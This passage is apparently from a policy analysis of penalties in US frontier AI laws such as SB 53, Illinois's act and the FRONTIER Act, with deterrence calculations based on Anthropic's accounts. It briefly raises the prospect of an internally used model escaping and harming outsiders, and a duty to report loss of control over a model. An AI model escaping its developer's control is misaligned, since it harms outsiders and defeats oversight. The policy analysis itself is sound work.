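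Qatalyst began its internal investigation in response to the SEC's earlier cases, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Qatalyst Partners LP* (2024). It collected messages from employees' phones and took its findings to the agency. It had also disciplined at least 17 people over such messages since 2012. This fits the reporting condition, since heavy fines on other firms had made staying silent financially riskier. But Qatalyst already had a better compliance record than most, and it came forward two and a half years after the SEC began its sweep. Firms that found similar messages and said nothing don't appear in the record.

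Leniency encourages reporting only if companies can predict it. The day before Qatalyst's settlement, the investment adviser Atom Investors paid no penalty after reporting itself, but the SEC did not explain why in its order, according to Morgan Lewis' *The SEC’s Recent Off-Channel Communications Settlements Create More Uncertainty* (2024). If a firm thinks it is equally likely to pay nothing or $10 million, its expected penalty is $5 million. The SEC was somewhat more consistent that month with 11 investment managers that had failed to file reports of their holdings. The two that came forward paid nothing, while penalties for the others ranged from $175,000 to $725,000, according to National Law Review's *Firms Fails to File 13Fs, Fines Follow* (2024).

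Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), removing the names before it shares them. If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, it still records the violation but waives the fine or licence suspension, as long as the violation was inadvertent and the person reported it within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover crimes, accidents or people with a recent violation. NASA has received more than two million reports, which suggests that people will admit mistakes when it is safe to do so, though we can't tell from the total how many would have reported without the waiver.

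Under a similar FAA programme, airlines can avoid a penalty if they disclose a violation before the agency learns of it, stop it at once and fix the cause. In 2007 Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had missed mandatory inspections for cracks on 46 aircraft, then kept flying them for several days. An FAA supervisor allowed this, and two of the agency's inspectors later exposed it to Congress. Southwest paid $7.5 million. A discount should therefore require the company to have stopped the violation, and someone other than the official who grants the discount should check that it has.

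Data breaches provide more direct evidence of hiding. The accounting researchers Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne compared cyberattacks disclosed by listed US companies with attacks that were discovered in other ways. Share prices fell by about 0.7% in the month of a disclosed attack and by about 3.6% when a withheld attack was revealed. They concluded that managers withhold the more serious attacks, though some of the larger fall may have been a reaction to the concealment itself.

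Uber hid a data breach in 2016 while the FTC was investigating an earlier one, which probably made disclosure look especially risky. Hackers had taken data on 57 million riders and drivers, and Uber paid them $100,000 and told the public a year later. It then paid $148 million to settle with the states, and a jury convicted its former security chief, Joe Sullivan, of obstructing the FTC's investigation.

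German law tries to avoid this problem by barring regulators from using a company's breach notice to fine that company without its consent, though they can still fine it based on other evidence. The rule's effect is hard to measure. The Netherlands has recorded more breach notices than Germany in recent years with about a fifth of the population, so other factors must matter a great deal.

### Vague promises

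Penalties can also make companies promise less. A developer that promises to test every model violates SB 53 if it misses one, so promising to test "where appropriate" is safer. A higher penalty cap gives developers more reason to choose the vague wording, and a discount for self-reporting doesn't change this, because the developer has no violation to report.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both reworded their safety policies since 2025, but competition explains the changes at least as well as fear of fines does. In April 2025, five months before SB 53 became law, OpenAI added a clause that lets it relax its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a promise not to train more powerful models unless it had adequate safeguards, citing competition and the lack of government action.

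A clearer sign of legal caution came in December 2025, when Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its older safety policy as a voluntary document. Breaking a promise that appears only in the voluntary document doesn't breach the framework. Anthropic could still be liable for a false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, but that violation is harder to prove and has an exemption for good faith. One benefit of the arrangement is that a company can set ambitious goals without risking a fine for missing them.

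One response is to require minimum content. SB 53 lists ten topics that a framework must cover, including the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous, the security of unreleased models and the risks of internal use. But a developer only has to describe how it "approaches" each one. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described the duty as explaining "whether and how" a developer manages the risks, so a developer could apparently comply by admitting that it does little. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) calls the result "disclosure of intentions". SB 53 does make it harder to weaken a framework quietly, because a developer must publish any material change within 30 days and justify it.

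The other response is to require an outside audit. Illinois will go further than California and New York by requiring one every year from 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess its internal controls. But the auditor checks the developer against the developer's own framework, and a vague framework is easier to comply with. Under a federal discussion draft by two sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, licensed verifiers would also judge whether a developer's measures against risk are adequate, according to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. That would remove most of the advantage of vague wording, but only if verifiers can tell which measures are adequate.

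### Whistleblowers, rewards and audits

A higher chance of discovery raises the expected penalty for hiding a problem, even if the fine stays the same. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation says in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that SB 53 has no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement depends on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

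Even if each employee is unlikely to speak up, a secret that many people know is hard to keep. If n people know about a violation and each independently has a chance q of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − q)^n

If each person who knows about a problem has a 5% chance (q) of exposing it, the chance of discovery is 23% when five people know and 64% when 20 do. Under SB 53's maximum fines, reporting is cheaper than hiding only if the chance of discovery is above one in two, so a company would need to expect at least 14 people to know. It could respond by telling fewer people, which would be bad for safety if the people left out could have fixed the problem. Protecting or paying whistleblowers raises q.

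California protects any employee who reports a violation of SB 53. It also protects people who report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law, but only if their job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed this group. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, also criticises the definition, but welcomes the duty to tell staff about their rights. The restriction matters because developers generally don't have to report a specific danger until it has caused harm (Transformer, *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*), so the state may depend on an employee to learn of it sooner.

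According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the law's whistleblower protections don't cover contractors or outside evaluators, although AI companies often use them to test models. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it, and brief their directors every quarter. The state can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliation. A lawsuit is a bigger threat because employees can ask a judge for an immediate order against the company, and once they show that their report contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove that it would have acted the same way without the report.

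Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* copies much of this. Its whistleblower duties start in January 2027, a year before its framework and audit duties, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that New York removed the whistleblower section from the RAISE Act. New York's general whistleblower law narrows the resulting gap. The Institute for Law & AI notes that this law already covers contractors and substantial dangers to the public, and it has no threshold of 50 deaths.

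None of the three AI laws pays whistleblowers a share of the fine. The study of corporate fraud that credited employees with 17% of discoveries suggests that rewards matter. Employees uncovered about 41% of cases in health care, where the False Claims Act pays people who expose fraud against the government, compared with 14% elsewhere. Other differences, such as how many health care employees see the bills, may explain some of the gap. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects, but only when a case brings in more than $1 million. Under that rule, a single violation of SB 53 would never earn a reward, because the fine can't exceed $1 million. If AI laws paid rewards this way, heavier penalties would help uncover problems.

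A company can't skip a compulsory audit to avoid creating evidence. Illinois requires developers to give auditors unredacted documents, bars developers and auditors from having a financial interest in each other, and prohibits payment that depends on the result. But the developer still chooses its auditor, and Arlen and Kraakman warn that a company can secretly bargain with the outside monitors it hires. The audit covers the act's section on frameworks and public statements but not its separate section on incident reports. An auditor might find an unreported incident while checking how the developer responds to incidents, but the act doesn't require the auditor to look for one.

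### Over-caution and smaller developers

The earlier worry that large penalties make companies too careful applies here too, and Arlen and Kraakman note that an excessive fine also leads companies to produce too little. The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, describes an extreme case in which the White House used export control law to order Anthropic to cut off foreign users from two models. Anthropic withdrew the models from everyone rather than risk breaching the order. But a wilful breach of US export controls can lead to prison, so the episode is poor evidence of how companies would respond to a $1 million civil penalty. Anthropic's decision probably also reflects how hard it is to tell which users are foreign.

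Over-reporting is a more relevant worry for incident rules. The economist Előd Takáts modelled banks that must report suspicious payments and found that excessive fines for failing to report one lead them to report too many, so investigators struggle to find the reports that matter. US financial firms now file more than four million such reports a year. SB 53 is unlikely to cause similar over-reporting because it defines critical safety incidents so narrowly, but it could if lawmakers both lowered the threshold and raised the fine. California still has to decide how to sort the incident reports it receives, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*.

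Trade groups criticised the Illinois bill over liability, unsettled standards and its effect on open-source work, while OpenAI and Anthropic supported it, according to Particle News' *Illinois Passes Bill Requiring Annual Third-Party Audits of Frontier AI*. The large companies' support fits the complaint that safety rules protect incumbents, who can spread the cost over more revenue. However, the main duties and all the fines for breaking them apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The California legislature found that the law should avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. In January 2026 the Institute for Law & AI could identify only one company, OpenAI, that publicly met both thresholds.

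The open-source complaint has slightly more basis. California's law covers only developers that use, or intend to use, the required computing power themselves, so it normally doesn't apply to a start-up that adapts someone else's model. Illinois's law defines a frontier developer more loosely and counts the original training run towards the computing total, so such a start-up could be unsure whether it has to report incidents. It still wouldn't face the fines unless its revenue, combined with any parent company's, passed the threshold.

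The revenue threshold protects small companies but weakens the incentive to report. A frontier developer with $400 million in revenue must report critical incidents in California, but the civil penalty doesn't apply to it. F_s is therefore zero, and under SB 53's fines alone, silence is always cheaper than reporting. The state then has to rely on the developer's conscience, the risk of lawsuits under other laws or an employee who speaks up.

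## What penalties and intent standards would deter a frontier AI developer?

To deter a developer, a fine must be at least the gain from the violation divided by the chance of paying. Nobody has published an estimate of either for frontier AI, so any calculation must combine company accounts with assumptions. Anthropic is a convenient example because it is preparing to sell shares to the public and filed an updated prospectus in November 2026. Using its accounts doesn't imply that it has broken a rule.

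### What a violation might be worth

Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the three months to 30 September, up from $11.6 billion in the previous three (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Its average weekly revenue therefore rose from about $890 million to $1.29 billion.

A developer that releases a model a week early earns one more week of extra revenue from it. If a major release accounts for a quarter of the $400 million rise, that week brings in $100 million. PitchBook (2026) estimates that Anthropic kept about 44% of its revenue in the second quarter after direct costs such as the computers that run its models, which would make the week worth $44 million. The week would be worth $18 million if the release accounts for a tenth of the rise, and $88 million if it accounts for half.

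These figures may be too high, because the company has been renting extra computing power at short notice, which costs more. They may also be too low. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the prospectus as claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless its AI learns to speed up its own development. Managers who believe that would pay far more than a week's profit to gain a week.

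Skipping an evaluation is worth more to a developer if the evaluation would delay the release. If other work would take just as long, skipping the evaluation saves only staff time and computing, which might cost $1 million. If the evaluation would delay the release by four days, skipping it is worth about $25 million. If the delay would be two weeks, at the highest weekly value, skipping it would be worth $176 million.

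Hiding an incident before a funding round could be worth much more. Anthropic raised $65 billion in 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*. Suppose a company raising that much had an incident that would lower its value by 0.7%, the average fall researchers found when listed companies disclosed a cyberattack. If the company hid the incident, existing owners would gain the $455 million (0.7% of $65 billion) that new investors overpaid. But California keeps incident reports confidential, so filing one would cost the owners money only if the report leaked. If the chance of a leak were one in ten, not filing would be worth about $45 million. Hiding a serious incident from investors can also be securities fraud, so the company would risk SEC penalties.

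| Violation | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model a week early | $18 million | $44 million | $88 million |
| Skipping an evaluation | $1 million | $25 million | $176 million |
| Not reporting an incident before a $65 billion funding round | Nothing, if investors wouldn't care | $45 million | $2.3 billion, if a 3.6% fall in value and a leak are both certain |

All these estimates assume that the company cares only about money. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' interests against those of the people it affects. A trust with no financial stake will generally be able to elect most of its directors. Such a company might obey a rule even when breaking it would be cheaper. Mowshowitz is less confident, noting that the founders and employees together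 can overrule the trust and arguing that the prospectus plays down the company's willingness to pay real costs for safety. A penalty has to work on the least scrupulous developer it covers, so it makes sense to set it as if developers cared only about money.

### A $50 million violation

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to run a certain test before every release, skips the test, and gains $50 million by releasing the model about a week early. Assume that the state has a 0.3 chance of detecting this and, if it does, a 0.4 chance of proving intent. Assume also that every other stage of enforcement succeeds and that the company pays at once. If the law requires intent for any fine, the chance of paying and the fine needed are

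p = 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12

F ≥ $50 million / 0.12 ≈ $417 million

Without the intent condition, p is 0.3 and the fine needed to deter the violation falls to $167 million. The table multiplies several maximum fines by each of the two probabilities. An expected penalty above $50 million deters the violation.

| Maximum fine | Expected penalty if intent is a condition | Expected penalty with no intent condition |
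|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $120,000 | $300,000 |
| $3 million, for a later violation | $360,000 | $900,000 |
| $1 million a day for 30 days | $3.6 million | $9 million |
| $1 million a day for 180 days | $21.6 million | $54 million |
| 3% of $10 billion in revenue | $36 million | $90 million |
| 3% of $33.3 billion in revenue | $120 million | $300 million |

The last row uses Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026, including the $4.73 billion that Fortune (2026) reported for the first quarter.

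Without the intent condition, the daily charge over 180 days and the 3% fine on a company with $10 billion in revenue also become large enough to deter. Removing the condition makes no practical difference under the current state caps. California's $1 million maximum is too small by a factor of 417 with the condition and 167 without it.

The EU's 3% ceiling comes closest to deterring a frontier developer, and because the Commission needs to show only negligence, its chance of proving fault should be well above 0.4. But the ceiling is based on revenue in the previous financial year, which can be far below current revenue at a fast-growing company. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion. At that rate, 3% of a year's revenue is $168 million, which would only just deter a $50 million violation even if the Commission could always prove fault. If the Commission uses the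 financial year before its decision, as it does in competition cases, a slow investigation would raise the ceiling.

A law can keep a role for intent at a lower cost. If any violation carries a fine F and proof of intent triples it, the expected penalty is

0.3 × (0.6 × F + 0.4 × 3F) = 0.54F

F must then be about $93 million, and the fine for a deliberate violation about $278 million. A company that made an honest mistake would pay much less than under a flat $167 million fine, and a deliberate violator would still lose money on average.

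None of these sums would ruin a large developer. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and $417 million is about 0.3% of that. The sums are also low estimates, because regulators drop some cases and companies delay payment. At the 10% discount rate used earlier, the $167 million fine would have to rise to $268 million if the company paid it five years late without interest.

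### If detection is better or worse

The 0.3 chance of detection is the least certain number in the calculation, so the next table varies it and keeps the $50 million gain and the 0.4 chance of proving intent the same.

| Chance of detection | Fine needed with no intent condition | Fine needed if intent is a condition |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1 billion | $2.5 billion |
| 10% | $500 million | $1.25 billion |
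| 30% | $167 million | $417 million |
| 60% | $83 million | $208 million |
| 95% | $53 million | $132 million |

Raising the detection rate from the lowest to the highest cuts the necessary fine by a factor of 19, while dropping the intent condition cuts it by a factor of 2.5. A legislature that can't agree on larger fines could therefore strengthen deterrence considerably by funding better detection. But a $1 million cap would be fifty times too small for this violation even if detection were certain. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the EU ceiling is large enough if the chance of detection is above one in six and fault is certain to be proved. If the Commission could prove fault only 40% of the time, it would have to detect 42% of violations.

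The true chance under SB 53 is probably nearer the top of the table than the bottom for anything inside a company. Americans for Responsible Innovation expects that without outside verification the law will be enforced only in "fairly egregious cases". Annual audits should make skipped tests easier to detect, since the auditor can ask for the results. They would also make intent easier to prove, because an auditor who finds a test missing will usually find the messages about why. Anthropic has agreed to host embedded evaluators, outside staff who work within the company, so it may already face higher odds of discovery than rivals that admit fewer outsiders.

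### What lawmakers and researchers have proposed

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in July, has the most detailed penalty design. Its penalty of $1 million a day applies to late incident reports, missing documents and breaches of a developer's own framework, and the government doesn't have to prove intent for any of them. In its duties for developers, the bill uses the word "knowingly" only for false statements in the report that accompanies a new model, and it exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith. The exemption adds little, since a developer that knows a statement is false can hardly be making it in good faith.

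Three features of the bill would fix weaknesses in the state laws. It would fine any frontier developer that fails to report an incident, whereas California exempts those with revenue below $500 million. It would require developers to report any loss of control over a model, even if no one died or was injured, so a developer would probably have to report an attack like the one on Hugging Face within 72 hours. It would also let state attorneys general sue for the same penalties if they opted in, which would reduce the risk that a friendly federal administration ignores violations. However, a federal suit would pause a state suit over the same conduct, and states could no longer enforce their own rules on frontier transparency, audits and incident reports, though they could still enforce general consumer protection laws.

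The bill's daily charge works poorly in the $50 million example because the developer collects most of its gain in the week after release. If it then runs the missing test and finishes 30 days later, the maximum fine is $30 million and the expected penalty is $9 million. The charge would have to run for 167 days for the expected penalty to equal the gain. A court might also decide that the developer broke its promise only once, on the day of release, so the charge would not build up daily.

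Other proposals would reward developers for cooperating. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) suggests a safe harbour that would reduce or waive penalties for a company that finds a violation through systematic auditing, discloses it promptly and corrects it. Serious and bad-faith cases would not qualify. This would encourage developers to look for problems, but immunity is too generous for a violation that has already earned $50 million, since the company could keep the money. With a cap of $1 million, there is also little penalty to reduce.

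*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes relying on lawsuits instead of fines. Developers that accepted oversight by a private body would be protected from damages claims when users cause harm by misusing a model. They could still be sued for their own conduct, such as letting a model used internally escape and harm outsiders, and consumer protection and other statutes would still apply. The threat of losing the protection could deter a developer more than a fine, but only if the developer expects large claims over misuse. Courts have not yet settled how often those claims will succeed.

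Fines for broken promises can't deter a developer that promised nothing. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that SB 53 doesn't require a company to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk it identifies in a model already on sale. The group wants federal agencies to set minimum standards and have emergency powers. In a confidential draft, Anthropic also accepts that the government should be able to block some models, but only those that threaten more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026).

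CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compared state bills up to June 2026 and found that the most demanding ones failed, while modest ones that matched what companies already did became law. But IAPP describes New York quickly following California as a "Sacramento Effect", so if California adopted a better penalty clause, other states might soon copy it.

### Other ways to make a violation unprofitable

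Legislators have several alternatives to a fixed cap. The table applies each to the $50 million example, in which the penalty must reach $167 million if the state doesn't have to prove intent.

| Design | What the state must prove besides the violation | Penalty in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling of three times the gain | How much the company gained | $150 million, or $200 million with disgorgement |
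| 10% of the computing cost of training, as in SB 1047 | What the training cost | $100 million for a $1 billion model |
| $1 million a day | The dates on which the violation began and ended | $30 million after 30 days |
| Tripling for each repeat, from $1 million | The earlier penalties | $1 million the first time, $243 million the sixth |
| Personal certification by an executive | That the certificate was false and, usually, that the executive knew | Depends on the sanction for the executive |
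| Order to withdraw the model | That the legal grounds for an order exist | About $16 million a day in lost profit, for a model that earns a fifth of Anthropic's revenue |

A fine that accrues daily requires the least proof. The state only has to establish when the violation began and ended, and anyone can check those dates if the document is public. Daily fines work best for late filings and worst for violations that benefit the company immediately, so a law could add a lump sum due on the first day.

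A gain-based ceiling is the only one of these designs that adjusts automatically to what the violation was worth. It is also the hardest to apply. In the estimates above, reasonable assumptions put the value of one week anywhere from $18 million to $88 million, and an expert witness could defend either figure. Courts can apply the SEC's version more easily because share trades have prices and dates. For AI developers, a gain-based ceiling would work best alongside a fixed alternative that applies when nobody can measure the gain.

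Training cost is easier to measure, but SB 1047 counted only the computing for one model, so a fine of 10% of that cost is too small in the example. The FRONTIER Act already uses a broader measure, a developer's spending on AI development over three years, to decide who is covered. Its largest category starts at $10 billion, so a maximum fine of 2% of that spending would be at least $200 million. Critics of SB 1047's fines could still object that spending is a poor measure of how dangerous a violation was.

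The grounds for raising fines on repeat violations are easy to prove because the earlier penalty is on record, and that record helps to show fault the second time. But the first violation costs the developer almost nothing. With a base fine of $1 million, a developer could commit five profitable violations before the fine became large enough to deter it, and the fine would rise only if the developer were caught each time.

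Facebook's 2019 settlement with the FTC requires personal certification by its chief executive, a measure that doesn't rely on the size of the company's fine. Signing makes it harder for an executive to claim that nobody told them about a duty. A company can offset an executive's fine with higher pay, as Admati and colleagues showed in their model, but it can't serve a prison sentence or a ban for them. The main drawback is that the state must again prove what one person knew.

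A withdrawal order can cost a developer more than any current fine. Suppose a model earns a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, about $37 million a day, or $16 million after direct costs. Withdrawing it for a little over ten days would cost the company $167 million, enough to deter the violation in the example. The real loss would be smaller if customers switched to the company's older models and larger if they went to a rival and stayed there. The order would also hurt customers who had done nothing wrong, which is a good reason to reserve it for danger or for a missing safeguard that the developer can quickly put in place.

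### Would lawsuits, customers and goodwill do the rest?

There is a serious case for modest fines. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* describes SB 53 as "preventive, not punitive". On this view, the fine only needs to make a breach official, and most of the harm to the developer then comes from lawsuits, lost customers and angry officials. The argument is convincing for a missing web page, since a developer gains little by not posting one.

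Lawsuits quickly followed the Hugging Face attack, and the court orders California wants could cost OpenAI much more than a $1 million fine. The California Attorney General's Office said the public should not have to bear the cost of protecting itself from the company's experiments. But this attack had a victim that noticed it, while a skipped test harms no one unless something later goes wrong, and private plaintiffs usually need a loss before they can claim damages. Even after a public incident, the state had to use a subpoena to get information, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

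Damages could strongly deter accidents that a developer can afford to pay for. Anthropic's $146.6 billion would cover a $1 billion accident many times over. It might not cover a far larger one, because the company has also committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. If the company failed, victims might have to compete with suppliers for what was left.

Customers are a weaker check. Banks and polluters lost little reputation when they harmed outsiders, though AI developers might be different because customers use closely related models. The months after the July attack are an early test. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic struggled in the third quarter relative to OpenAI and others, mainly because of the quality of the models available. If the attack drove customers away from OpenAI, the quality of its product outweighed that loss. This is only one quarter's evidence,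 and rival developers had their own incidents that summer, so customers who cared about safety had no obvious alternative. Customers did respond to price. Anthropic reported in its filing that price cuts and discounts reduced its third-quarter revenue by about $600 million compared with the previous quarter.

Better public information could strengthen this check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) argues that scoring companies' frameworks would let outsiders see whether practices improve or slip over time and help investors judge their exposure to AI risks. But these scores assess what a company has written, so a developer could score well for promising a test that it then skipped.

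Losing a government's goodwill can cost a developer far more than any fine in current law. In 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label it usually reserves for foreign adversaries. Fortune (2026) reported that the company said this could jeopardise billions of dollars in revenue, at least a thousand times California's cap. But the dispute began over the limits Anthropic wanted to place on military uses of its models, not a breach of a safety law. The threat of losing goodwill deters violations only if they reliably lead to that loss. If officials can punish a company for being too cautious, or spare one they like, the threat may push developers to please officials more than to keep their safety promises.

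Pressure from lawsuits, customers and officials therefore adds most to a fine's deterrent effect after a public accident and least when a breach stays inside the company. Breaches that stay internal are also the hardest to detect, so they need the largest legal penalties.

### A penalty for each duty

Filing a form late and hiding an incident call for different fines. The amounts below are maximums for a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, and courts would set most fines much lower.

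| Duty | Fault standard | Unit | Maximum | Other remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filing on time | Strict liability | Each day late | $50,000 a day, plus 25% for each earlier violation | Publish the names of late filers |
| Accurate statements | Negligence, with triple penalties for knowledge or recklessness | Each statement, whatever its audience | $10 million or the gain, whichever is greater, before tripling, plus disgorgement | Published correction |
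| Following its own framework | Strict liability for promises that can be checked, negligence for matters of judgement | Each model, plus each day until the developer fixes the breach | 1% of revenue plus $1 million a day, up to 3% of revenue | Order to do the missing work by a set date |
| Reporting incidents | Strict liability, with the deadline running from when a careful developer would have noticed | Each incident | 3% of revenue | Outside investigation with access to the logs |
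| Obeying an order | Strict liability for fines, wilfulness for criminal charges | Each day | All revenue from the restricted model | Injunction, and a ban on responsible executives |

The filing penalty is modeled on the FEC's fines for late reports, which show that an agency can set small fines by formula and collect them without litigating motives. The fine for a 30-day delay would be up to $1.5 million, more than the developer would save in staff time. Regulators should fine every late filer, because the SEC's occasional sweeps left most late filers with little reason to expect a fine. They should publish late filers' names only when the documents are meant to be public, since naming a company that filed an incident report late would reveal the incident.

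Negligence should be enough to penalize a false statement. The best reason is the SEC's case against Jeffrey Cutter, which the agency won on negligence and lost on scienter. The fine should triple for a knowing falsehood, to preserve the moral distinction between lying and carelessness. Fines should be counted per statement, because counting per reader would turn one careless sentence on a popular website into billions of dollars in fines. If a company earned $45 million from a knowing falsehood, the maximum fine would be $135 million, plus $45 million in disgorgement. With a 0.3 chance of paying, the expected penalty would be $54 million, enough to deter the company.

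A breach of the framework needs a large penalty from the first day, because the developer gains as soon as it skips a test. In the $50 million example, the maximum penalty for completing a test 30 days late would be $100 million plus $30 million for the delay. That deters if the chance of detection is above about 38%, so this penalty depends on audits or an equally good way to find breaches. SB 53 is unclear about what counts as a violation, and counting violations by model would settle much of that. The French cookie cases support ordering developers to do the missing work, because companies made changes when the regulator named a specific fault and a deadline, and were slow to make others. The law would also need to set minimum content for frameworks, or heavy fines for broken promises would lead developers to promise less.

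Failure to report an incident needs the highest maximum fine of the four reporting and safety duties because it is the hardest violation to detect. If a developer gains $45 million by not reporting and the state would find out 15% of the time, the fine must be $300 million, or 3% of $10 billion. The chance of detection could be higher, since Dyck and colleagues estimated that about a third of large corporate frauds are detected, but investors and customers aren't looking for incidents inside a company. The deadline rule comes from the Irish decision against Twitter, which treated the company as aware of a breach on the day it should have known about it. A developer that reports late but before anyone else finds out should pay less, though never less than it gained by waiting.

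Orders need the strongest penalties, and the government will usually find out if a developer openly defies one. The FRONTIER Act would fine developers up to $10 million a day for breaking an emergency order, whatever they intended, and would reserve prison, for up to ten years, for people who break one wilfully. But with the model that earns $16 million a day after direct costs, a developer could pay the maximum fine and still make $6 million a day. Similarly, Google obeyed in France, but the threatened fine of €100,000 a day was too small to explain why. A fine equal to the model's full revenue, $37 million a day in this example, would remove the profit without requiring an estimate of costs.

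When an order covers a model that only the developer's own staff use, revenue doesn't reflect what the developer gains from it, because the gain is faster research. Deterrence then has to come mostly from the threat to individuals. Tesla's investors showed in 2018 how much a company can value keeping its chief executive. The FRONTIER Act also limits a company's ability to delay. A company can seek a quick hearing and then challenge a final order in court, but the order stays in force unless a judge suspends it, and the company can't contest the order's validity again when the government sues to enforce it. By contrast, phone companies that refuse to pay FCC penalties can dispute everything again at trial.
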